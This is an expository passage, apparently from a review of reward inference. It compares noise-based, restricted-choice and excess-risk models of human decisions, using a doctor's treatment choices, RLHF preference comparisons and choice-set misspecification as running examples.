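Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers tracked for 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most likely route under trajectory noise matched 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove, compared with 77.3% under action noise and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The trajectory model also gave the drivers' routes almost three times as much probability, by geometric mean, as the action model. Part of this difference in probability may arise because they fitted the trajectory model, which was their own, to a smaller class of reasonably good routes, leaving fewer routes to share the probability.

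### When chance affects the outcome

Trajectory noise has a problem when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose the doctor can choose between two drugs with the same expected reward, one with a certain effect and one that works well or badly with equal probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of the trajectories then combines the spread in the person's choices with the spread in what happens afterwards. Here the second drug's uncertain effect adds as much entropy as the second ward did, so maximising the total would have the doctor choose that drug two thirds of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards highly random states.

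The 2008 paper approximates the effect of chance by multiplying exp(total reward) by the probability of the chance events along the way, which leads to a different error. If the uncertain drug yields +2 or −2 with equal probability and the certain one yields 0, with β = 1, the weights are ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76 and 1. The formula therefore predicts that the doctor chooses the uncertain drug 79% of the time, as if the doctor could partly choose its outcome. An observer who used this formula and saw the doctor choose both drugs equally often would wrongly infer a preference for the certain one.

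In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximising the causal entropy instead, which measures only how random each action is given the state in which the person takes it. The resulting policy is a Boltzmann distribution over "soft" Q-values, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) describes. Soft Q-values average over chance events as usual but add a bonus for having several good options later. In the ward example, the bonus for keeping the patient is log(2)/β, which again gives a probability of two thirds. In tasks without chance events, maximising causal entropy gives exactly the 2008 model, according to *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

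| Assumption | Doctor keeps the patient | Doctor chooses the uncertain drug |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each action | 50% | 50% |
| Noise over trajectories (2008 approximation) | 67% | 79% |
| Causal entropy | 67% | 50% |

### Similar trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues regard equal shares for equally good trajectories as an advantage. But if the two wards are interchangeable, this is the same mistake as in the example of the red and blue buses. A doctor who is indifferent between keeping patients and sending them home should keep half of them, however many wards there are. Noise in each action gives this answer only because the doctor first decides whether to keep the patient. If the doctor chose directly between home, ward A and ward B, it would also give each option a third. In another task, the order of the steps might not group similar options together.

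Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that near-duplicates are unavoidable when people can vary their behaviour continuously. A doctor can adjust a treatment's dose and timing by any small amount, but there may be only one way to send a patient home. A robot arm can take countless similar paths through open space but few through a narrow gap. The Boltzmann model therefore assigns a type of behaviour more probability simply because it has many variants.

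Their correction, called LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory ξ by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′,

where R is the total reward, with β absorbed into it, and the integral runs over all available trajectories ξ′. The similarity s is proportional to exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the distance between the two trajectories' features, such as their length or their clearance from an obstacle. The bandwidth h determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If three identical paths lead to the right and one very different path leads to the left, each right-hand path has its weight divided by three, and together they count as one option.

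Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people recruited online, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path of equal length around an obstacle, with a third, worse path as the attention check, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two additional paths on the right that were similar to the first and just as good. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left should fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points, so the added paths may still have had a modest effect.

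An observer who uses the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because the model gives it a low probability whatever the person's values, and too much from one with few. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS inferred rewards more accurately than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS, and that the Boltzmann model was more accurate when they followed it. Whether LESS improves inference therefore depends on which model better describes real people.

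In a further test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because nobody can list every possible path, the observer has to compare a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with different small samples, LESS generally gave more consistent results from a single demonstration, but it gave less consistent results when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. They had no record of what the participants valued, so the test could measure only consistency. With LESS, someone also has to choose the features that make two trajectories similar, much as someone has to choose the groups in nested logit.

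### Comparing segments: partial return or regret

So far the person has been acting, but AI developers also ask people to watch two short segments of behaviour and say which they prefer. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons requires a score for each segment, and researchers disagree about what that score should be.

Most work uses the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Writing G(A) for the partial return of segment A, and leaving β in the scale of the rewards,

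P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment departs from optimal behaviour. They define

regret(A) = sum of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] over the steps t in A,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

For example, a van might get a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. In one segment it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

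The models also differ in how they account for luck. Suppose two doctors with c = 0.1 each see a patient with a 30% risk of a heart attack. One treats and the other sends the patient home, and both patients turn out to be healthy. The partial returns are −0.1 and 0, so the doctor who sent the patient home has the higher return. But treating was the optimal decision and has no regret, while sending the patient home has a regret of q − c = 0.2, whatever happens to the patient.

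### What people did in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online, who judged the route of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values, presented as dollars, and practised driving the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

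The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the person's answer, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

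Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers and checked how well a van would do if it followed them. With roughly 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, defined as a normalised score above 0.9. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The test favoured the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve its results. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than random driving.

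The regret model requires people to recognise good behaviour. The researchers made the best route hard to work out, so this assumption was partly false, but the model still did well. *SP3O* (2026) considers the assumption too strong and proposes an intermediate model, which takes future reward into account but assumes less about the person. The delivery task involved no chance, so it could not show whether people would side with the lucky doctor or the one who made the better decision.

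### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, the developers will mistake the function they learn for a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this function approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of a step's regret. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for worse actions.

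Using the exact advantage function as a reward does no harm, because the highest achievable total is 0 and an agent reaches it only by taking the best action at every step. This reward can even speed up training, since the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

Errors in the learned function can still do harm. Adding the same constant to every step's score does not change the comparison between two segments of equal length, so the preferences do not determine that constant. In the van example, a step towards the destination should score 0 and a step away −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, driving one step forward and one step back scores 1 in total, and the van will drive back and forth forever instead of reaching its destination. If the scores are too low, a system may end a task too soon.

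In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could predict the better method from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, where every step earns 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

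The mistake may explain why partial return works well for language models. Developers usually collect comparisons of single responses and train the model to maximise the score of its next response, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the effect on later turns. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret account to unfinished reasoning, arguing that people judge it by where they expect it to lead and by the best alternative.

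### Changing how people compare

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training people or asking them a different question could change which model they follow. Using the delivery task again, they trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten by regret. Both groups moved significantly towards their assigned model compared with an untrained group. When they repeated this with new participants who then judged a different task, only the partial-return training had a significant effect. Even so, the untrained participants fitted the regret model better than the trained ones fitted the partial-return model.

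The wording of the question also mattered, though less. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change how well regret fitted the answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which separates good decisions from good luck. Here they compared regret with a third model, the change in expected return, which scores a segment by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, minus the value of where it starts. Without chance events, this score equals minus the regret, but with them the score also depends on luck. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour this third model, but it moved people significantly towards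 regret. These results are preliminary because each group had only ten people.

The researchers suggest asking more than one kind of question, since each can reveal something different. If people judge outcomes without noise, they will prefer sending a healthy patient home to treating one whatever their c, so the observer learns nothing about c from that answer. If they judge decisions instead, and say that treating a patient with a 30% risk was right, the observer learns that their c is at most 0.3.

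## People as choosing the best within limits

An emergency doctor who never looks at the ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, will make the same mistake with every patient whose symptoms look mild but whose ECG is alarming. The noise model can't represent this, because in that model the chance of treatment depends only on q, the patient's risk given all the evidence. But her decisions may still be the best she can make from what she does look at. In a restricted-choice model, a person picks the best option by their own values, but from a smaller set than an outsider might suppose, so all of their errors come from the limits of that set.

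Laidlaw and Russell prefer this model to the noise model partly because it does not require people to decide at random. It also suits a busy emergency room, where a doctor may have time to weigh only a few pieces of data. Most importantly, an observer who knows which data the doctor leaves out can account for that and still infer her values.

### Limits on rules

A decision rule h says, for every possible observation x, whether to treat (1) or not (0). A hypothesis class H is a set of such rules. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor uses the rule in H with the lowest risk:

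h_c minimises R_c(h) over all rules h in H,

where R_c(h) is the risk of rule h for loss parameter c. If H contains every possible rule, this is the flawless doctor, who treats when q ≥ c. If H contains only rules based on blood pressure and heart rate, even the best rule in H may be a poor one. Machine learning researchers often study the reverse problem, in which they know the loss and look for the best rule in a class. Here the observer knows the class and looks for the loss.

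As c rises, needless treatment matters more, so the doctor should treat fewer patients. Laidlaw and Russell's method requires that a rise in c never leads her to treat someone she would have sent home at a lower c. They define the optimal subset of H as the rules that are best in H for at least one value of c. This subset is monotone if, for any two of its rules, one treats everyone the other treats.

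The condition can fail if the doctor considers only two rules, such as treating everyone with chest pain and treating everyone with an abnormal ECG. If a higher c made her switch from the first rule to the second, she would stop treating some patients but start treating those with an abnormal ECG and no chest pain. The condition always holds when the rules in H compare a single score with different cutoffs, or when H contains every rule that uses a particular set of features, such as blood pressure and heart rate.

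If the optimal subset is monotone, each patient has a single switching point, which Laidlaw and Russell call the induced posterior probability:

q_H(x) = the highest c at which the best rule in H still treats patient x.

(Strictly, it is the least upper bound of those values, or 0 if there are none.) The doctor treats when q_H(x) > c and does not when q_H(x) < c, as a flawless doctor does with q(x). When H contains all the rules that use certain features, q_H(x) is the probability of a heart attack given those features alone.

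The switching point behaves like a probability because the doctor's choices bound the average risk of the patients she stops treating as c rises. Consider the patients she would treat at c but not at a higher value c′. Their average risk must be at least c if treating them is worthwhile at c, and at most c′ if dropping them is worthwhile at c′. Their average risk therefore approaches c as c′ approaches c.

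To infer c, the observer sorts the patients by q_H instead of q and finds where the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ) / (p_c ε) decisions are enough. This is the same bound as for a flawless doctor, except that p_c is now the density of q_H around c.

Ignoring evidence can change the density a lot, because it moves the probabilities towards the average. A doctor who ignored everything would treat all her patients or none, so her decisions would reveal only whether c is above or below the overall risk. But ignoring evidence can also help the observer. If the ECG settled every case, a flawless doctor's decisions would reveal nothing about c, whereas a doctor who ignored the ECG would still face uncertain cases, and the observer could find her c from those.

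### A doctor who ignores the ECG

Suppose that patients have either mild or medium symptoms, and that the doctor treats everyone with medium symptoms and nobody with mild ones. The table gives made-up risks for each kind of patient.

| Symptoms | Risk with normal ECG | Risk with abnormal ECG | Average risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.01 (5 in 6 patients) | 0.55 (1 in 6) | 0.1 | Does not treat |
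| Medium | 0.05 (2 in 3) | 0.80 (1 in 3) | 0.3 | Treats |

An observer who knows that she ignores the ECG uses the average risks. She treats at 0.3 and declines at 0.1, so her c is above 0.1 and at most 0.3. This means that, in her view, a missed heart attack is between about two and nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Observing more decisions will not narrow this range, because no patients have an induced posterior between 0.1 and 0.3, but finer grades of symptoms would.

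An observer who assumes that she uses the ECG will find no value of c that fits the same record. She treats patients with medium symptoms and a normal ECG, at q = 0.05, so c can be at most 0.05. She declines to treat patients with mild symptoms and an abnormal ECG, at q = 0.55, so c must be above 0.55.

This contradiction shows the observer that the assumption is wrong. An observer who used the Boltzmann formula would instead get an estimate, and it would change with the mix of patients even if the doctor's values and rule stayed the same. If half the patients have mild symptoms, the best-fitting curve gives c = 0.18, which happens to be in the right range. If four fifths do, it gives c = 0.72, which would mean that the doctor minded a needless treatment far more than a missed heart attack.

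Knowing that c is between 0.1 and 0.3 is enough to improve on the doctor. For any c in that range, the best rule that uses both symptoms and ECG is to treat exactly the patients with an abnormal ECG. With 1,000 patients, half of them with mild symptoms, the doctor misses 50 heart attacks and treats 350 people needlessly. The ECG rule misses about 21 and treats about 71 needlessly.

### When the observer does not know the limit

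Usually an observer can only guess what the doctor leaves out. Laidlaw and Russell therefore consider a family of hypothesis classes and assume that the doctor uses the best rule in one of them, but the observer doesn't know which. One family has a class for every subset of the features, so it covers any doctor who ignores some of the data. Another has a class for every way of weighting the features. It covers a doctor who may give a test too much or too little weight but then chooses the best cutoff for the resulting score.

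In the example, the observer might consider three classes of rules: those based on symptoms, on the ECG, or on both. The doctor treats some patients with a normal ECG and not others, so the ECG class doesn't fit the record. Optimal use of both doesn't fit either, as we have seen. Only the symptoms class remains, so the observer again concludes that c is between 0.1 and 0.3.

The observer has more trouble when a rule from the wrong class makes almost the same decisions as the doctor. Laidlaw and Russell define the minimum disagreement between the doctor's rule h and another class H̃ as

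MD(h, H̃) = the smallest value of P(h̃(X) ≠ h(X)) over all rules h̃ in H̃,

that is, the share of patients on whom h and the closest rule in H̃ differ. (Again, this is strictly a limit if no rule attains it.) If half the patients have mild symptoms, the best imitation based on the ECG alone differs from the doctor's rule for 42% of patients. Among the optimal rules that use both symptoms and ECG, the closest is to treat everyone except those with mild symptoms and a normal ECG. It differs for only 8%, so the observer needs more decisions to rule it out.

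A close imitation does no harm if it implies nearly the same c. To guarantee this, Laidlaw and Russell assume a condition called MD-smoothness. Writing opt(H̃) for the optimal subset of H̃, which must be monotone, the condition is that for every class H̃ in the family and every alternative value c′,

MD(h_c′, opt(H̃)) ≤ (1 + α|c′ − c|) × MD(h_c, opt(H̃)),

where α is a fixed number. In words, if some optimal rule in another class nearly matches what the doctor does, then some optimal rule in that class must also nearly match what she would do if her c were slightly different. If the match is perfect at her actual c, it must be perfect at every other c too.

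Under this condition, the observer can choose any class and any value of c that together fit every decision on record. The estimate will be within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions is of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is an upper limit on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. The VC dimension is the largest number of patients for whom the rules in the family can produce every possible combination of decisions.

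The main change is that the number of decisions needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. An observer who wants five times the precision needs five times as many decisions if the class is known, but up to about 25 times as many if it is not. The difference comes from the patients near the threshold. The patients whom the doctor would drop if her c rose by ε/2 make up at least p_c ε/2 of all patients, and their average risk is close to c. Smoothness ensures that the observer's candidate class would drop nearly the same group if its own c rose correspondingly, and the average risk of the group it would drop is at least the observer's estimate. If the two groups overlap almost entirely, their average risks are close, so the estimate can't be much above c. A similar argument shows that it can't be much below.

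The groups can differ by only about a fraction ε of their size if their average risks are to be within about ε. The candidate rule must therefore agree with the doctor on all but roughly p_c ε² of patients, and the observer needs about 1/(p_c ε²) decisions to establish that. When the class is known, the observer needs only one patient on each side of the threshold.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that this larger number of decisions is sometimes necessary. They construct a problem in which any method needs a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε². In another construction, the number needed grows with the square root of d, whereas the number in their guarantee grows with d. They leave the exact number required as an open problem.

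The result is better when the doctor just ignores some features. Suppose the record contains n features and the doctor uses s of them, but the observer doesn't know which ones or how many. The observer looks for the explanation that fits every decision using the fewest features. The term d in the formula then becomes s × log n, which grows only slowly as irrelevant features are added to the record.

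This follows from counting the possible rules. There are at most (n + 1)^s ways to choose up to s features. Once the features are fixed, an optimal rule compares a single probability with a cutoff, so such rules can divide k patients in at most k + 1 ways. The total is at most (k + 1)(n + 1)^s, which soon becomes smaller than the 2^k possible combinations of decisions as k grows. For a doctor who uses three features, the resulting limit on the VC dimension is 27 if the record has 20 features and 60 if it has 1,000.

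The guarantee still depends on smoothness. For ignored features, Laidlaw and Russell show that smoothness holds if every alternative set of features either gives exactly the same risk for every patient or leads to different decisions for at least some minimum share of patients. (They also assume that the induced posteriors are not too concentrated anywhere.) Two blood tests that almost always agree could violate the condition on features, because it would be very hard to tell which one a doctor used.

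### Different values, identical decisions

Without smoothness, the observer may never learn c. Laidlaw and Russell prove this with an example that we can recast as two doctors and two test scores, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The scores always have the same sign, and apart from that they vary independently and evenly. The risk of a heart attack is

2/3 + (2/15)x₁ + (8/15)x₂ if both scores are negative,

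1/3 + (8/15)x₁ + (2/15)x₂ if both are positive.

The first doctor looks only at x₁. When x₁ is just below 0, x₂ is −½ on average, so the average risk is 2/3 − 4/15 = 2/5. When x₁ is just above 0, x₂ is ½ on average, so the average risk is also 1/3 + 1/15 = 2/5. The average risk rises with x₁, so if she has c = 2/5, she treats exactly the patients with x₁ ≥ 0. The second doctor looks only at x₂. The same calculation gives an average risk of 3/5 at x₂ = 0, so if he has c = 3/5, he treats exactly the patients with x₂ ≥ 0.

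Since the two scores always have the same sign, both doctors treat the same patients. Yet they have opposite priorities, since she considers a missed heart attack one and a half times as bad as a needless treatment, and he considers it two thirds as bad. We can't tell which of them produced the record, however many decisions it contains.

Both doctors see plenty of patients near their thresholds, so the problem does not come from a lack of uncertain cases. If the observer knew which score the doctor used, c would be easy to find. The example violates smoothness because the two doctors' decisions match perfectly only at these particular values of c. If her c rose to 0.45, she would stop treating patients with x₁ between 0 and about 0.09, and no cutoff on x₂ would select the same patients for treatment. More records from the same kind of patients won't help tell the doctors apart, but asking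 them which test they look at would. A patient whose two scores had opposite signs would also distinguish them.

### Limits on options

A hypothesis class limits which rules a person can follow. In other tasks, the natural limit is on the options, and researchers call the set of options a choice set. Laidlaw and Russell regard their model as a special case of choice from such a set, in which each option is a complete decision rule.

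The formalism that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice consists of a choice set and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The translation is needed because people often respond with something that has no reward of its own, such as a push or a button press. The table shows how this works for four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What an option means for the robot |
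|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping for good, or continuing as planned |

Jeon and colleagues then apply the Boltzmann formula to the translated options, so that the probability of option o is proportional to exp(β × r(ψ(o))). If the person chooses perfectly, the formula reduces to a set of constraints. When the person picks o*, the reward function must satisfy

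r(ψ(o*)) ≥ r(ψ(o)) for every option o in the choice set.

An observer can therefore learn only about differences between options in the set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the observer may learn whether the robot should avoid the rug, but not whether the goal is worth reaching. The same is true if the person pushes the robot off the rug, because no possible push changes where the path ends. The observer can learn that the goal matters from a demonstration, because the person could have ended the path elsewhere.

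People also choose which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues suggest learning from that choice too. If someone switches the robot off when they could have pushed it, they may have thought that no small adjustment would be enough. But this inference holds only if the person knew they could push it. Similarly, leaving the robot on suggests approval only if the person was watching it.

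### When the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

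If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the robot can tell that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe behaviour. They therefore study the cases in which the choice is inside the assumed set and so doesn't reveal the error. They classify these cases by how the assumed set overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person.

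They tested each type of mismatch in four simulated 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The reward depended on how much lava the path crossed, whether it reached the goal (worth 2) and how long it took. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set. A simulated robot then inferred the reward twice, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one. Regret here means the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so a negative value means the mistake helped. Each row of the table summarises 24 runs.

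| Assumed set compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few runs with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. That mean is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because there were so few runs and the outliers were so large. The differences between the first three rows are too small to mean much.

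However, Freedman and colleagues can explain why the last type is the most dangerous. In one case, the person could take only two paths, both long and both through lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the person had rejected. The chosen path was the worst in the assumed set, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth. When the assumed set also contained the rejected path, the robot learned that the person disliked lava, but still inferred that they preferred long paths. If an assumed set includes everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options, the choice cannot look like the worst option in the set.

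Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mismatches do no harm on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the observer is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. If one mistake makes the robot do worse, the reverse mistake makes it do better by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. This is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be this balanced, because observers often assume that people considered every available option, when people usually consider fewer.

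Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This avoids the worst type of mismatch, but it isn't safe, as the peanut example shows, because the assumed set there is too large. They also tested a fifth grid, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take the word "goal" to mean the end. The robot's assumed set had one additional path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That path led to a regret of 0.666, because the robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it. The choice sets in the main experiment were random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, so the average results may provide little information about the limits real people have.

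### Consideration sets in economics

Economists face the same problem with shoppers. They distinguish the feasible set, everything the shopper could buy, from the consideration set, the products the shopper weighs up. Studies of consumer choice in the tradition of McFadden assume that the analyst knows what each person chose from. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that analysts often don't, because search costs, brand preferences or cognitive limits can narrow the set in ways they can't see. Buying A shows a preference for A over B only if the person considered B, so the basic argument of revealed preference no longer holds. At the extreme, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, the choice sets alone determine what people choose. For example, if every shopper considered only one product, analysts could learn nothing about taste from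 sales.

One solution is to restrict the form that preferences can take. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) assumes that a single number describes each person's preferences, and that the preference between any two options switches at only one value of that number. Under these assumptions and some standard conditions on the data, it shows how to recover a population's distribution of preferences for almost any process that determines which options people consider. The doctor's preferences have this property, because for a patient with risk q, the preference switches from treating to not treating only at c = q. The monotone condition in Laidlaw and Russell's work plays a similar role by ensuring that each decision changes at most once as c rises.

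Another solution is to observe the same people repeatedly. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows how to recover choice sets and preferences together from such data. The method requires either a long enough record for each person or a fairly small number of possible choice sets. Aguiar and Kashaev applied it to household purchases of breakfast cereal and found that ignoring the hidden choice sets can bias estimates of people's preferences.

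*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) adds an explicit model of attention to the standard random-utility model, which on its own cannot identify preferences when consideration is limited. The paper also describes studies that use additional evidence, such as surveys, or that assume advertising changes what people consider but not what they like. A hospital might have comparable evidence if its computers record which test results each doctor opens. Those records would help distinguish the two doctors with c = 2/5 and c = 3/5, who make identical decisions.

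### Errors within the set and limits outside the family

A restricted-choice model assumes that people never make mistakes within their set. Laidlaw and Russell's method looks for a rule that fits every decision, so a single slip can leave no rule that fits. If the doctor who ignores the ECG accidentally treats one patient with mild symptoms, no class based on symptoms and ECG will fit her record. If the record has hundreds of features, some odd combination of them may fit the slip, and the observer may then infer both the wrong limit and the wrong c. Adding noise to the choice, as Jeon and colleagues do, allows for slips, but the observer must again decide what form the noise takes.

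The model also requires the doctor to know how the evidence she uses relates to risk. To choose the best rule based on symptoms, she has to know that patients with medium symptoms have an average risk of 0.3. If she wrongly believes it is 0.15 and her c is 0.2, she will send them home, and the observer will conclude that her c is above 0.3. The observer will also overestimate the c of a doctor who halves every probability, because her decisions match those of a flawless doctor with a higher c. The loss a doctor minimises also matters when her choice of rules is restricted, because a substitute loss that would lead a flawless doctor to the right rule may lead a restricted one to a different rule.

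The true limit may also lie outside the family the observer considers. A doctor might use the ECG only when the ward is quiet, or she might notice something about the patient that never reaches the record. In the second case she has evidence the observer lacks, so no subset of the recorded features matches the evidence she used. Laidlaw and Russell's paper is theoretical and doesn't test how often real doctors fit its proposed families.

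An observer who overlooks a decision maker's limits can mistake them for prejudice. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and treating a difference as a sign that the doctor is unfair. Suppose a doctor has c = 0.2 for everyone but reads the ECG only for insured patients. If four fifths of the uninsured patients have mild symptoms and the risks are those in the earlier table, an observer who fits the Boltzmann formula will estimate c at 0.72 for the uninsured. She will seem to care much less about missing a heart attack in these patients. They do receive worse care, but the remedy is for her to read their ECGs.

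## People as close to optimal: bounds on excess risk

The noise model and the restricted-choice model both specify what form a person's errors take, and both can mislead an observer when the errors take another form. A more cautious observer could assume only that the person does not do too badly. For the doctor, this means that her excess risk is at most some number Δ:

R_c(h) ≤ R_c(best possible rule) + Δ,

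where h is the rule she follows and c is her own loss parameter. She may slip at random, ignore the ECG, halve every probability or do all three, as long as the average cost of her errors, by her own values, stays within Δ.

The model therefore covers both random and systematic errors, but the observer usually gets a range of values for c rather than a single value, no matter how long the record is. Laidlaw and Russell set the model aside for this reason.

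### Two doctors who follow one rule

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer cannot always recover c under this assumption. For any Δ up to 1 and any ε below ¼, they give an example in which the patients whose q lies between ½ − 2ε and ½ + 2ε are spread evenly with density Δ. The other patients are obvious cases, half with q = 0 and half with q = 1. The doctor treats everyone whose q is at least ½ − ε.

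This rule is optimal for a doctor with c = ½ − ε. A doctor with c = ½ + ε should treat fewer patients, but the same rule is still within Δ of optimal for her. It gives the wrong decision only for patients between the two thresholds, who make up a fraction 2εΔ of the total. Bounding the loss for each of them loosely by 2 gives a total of at most 4εΔ, which is less than Δ because ε is below ¼.

The two doctors leave identical records, so any method will be wrong by ε or more at least half the time for at least one of them, no matter how many decisions it is given. With ε = 0.2, one doctor considers a missed heart attack more than twice as bad as a needless treatment, and the other considers it less than half as bad.

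If both doctors were flawless, only one would treat the first patient between the two thresholds, and we could tell the doctors apart. Here both treat that patient, so waiting for such a patient does not help.

The example is a worst case because it contains so few borderline patients. If Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, only 0.8% of patients are borderline, and a doctor can handle them badly with almost no effect on her average. The second doctor's exact excess risk is 2ε²Δ, or 0.0008, which is less than a tenth of what the assumption allows. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much we could learn from a bound on excess risk in a hospital with more uncertain cases.

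### How wide the range is

Suppose that q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the record shows the doctor switching at a threshold t. If her true c is below t, she wrongly sends home the patients between c and t, and each of them adds q − c to her expected loss. Her excess risk is the integral of q − c from c to t, which is

(t − c)²/2.

The result is the same if c is above t. Since the excess risk is at most Δ, c must lie within √(2Δ) of t. For Δ = 0.005, c must lie within 0.1 of t.

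The doctor with c = 0.1 who halves every probability treats only when q is at least 0.2, so her excess risk here is exactly 0.005. An observer who allows Δ = 0.005 will conclude that c is between 0.1 and 0.3, a range that includes the true value as its lower endpoint.

If the patients near the threshold have density p instead of 1, the range becomes

t ± √(2Δ/p).

With Δ = 0.005, a density of 4 narrows the range around t to ±0.05, and a density of 0.1 widens it to ±0.32. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, p equals Δ, so the formula would give ±1.41, wider than the whole scale on which c lies. More decisions from the same kind of patients help the observer locate t but do not narrow the range around it.

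More borderline patients narrow the range for c, provided that the doctor's excess risk stays within Δ. But a value of Δ that holds for one mix of patients may not hold for another, because a doctor who errs on borderline patients does worse on average when she sees more of them. If the density of patients near her threshold doubles, the doctor who halves probabilities has an excess risk of 0.01. An observer who still assumed a Δ of 0.005 would get a range of about 0.13 to 0.27, which excludes her true c.

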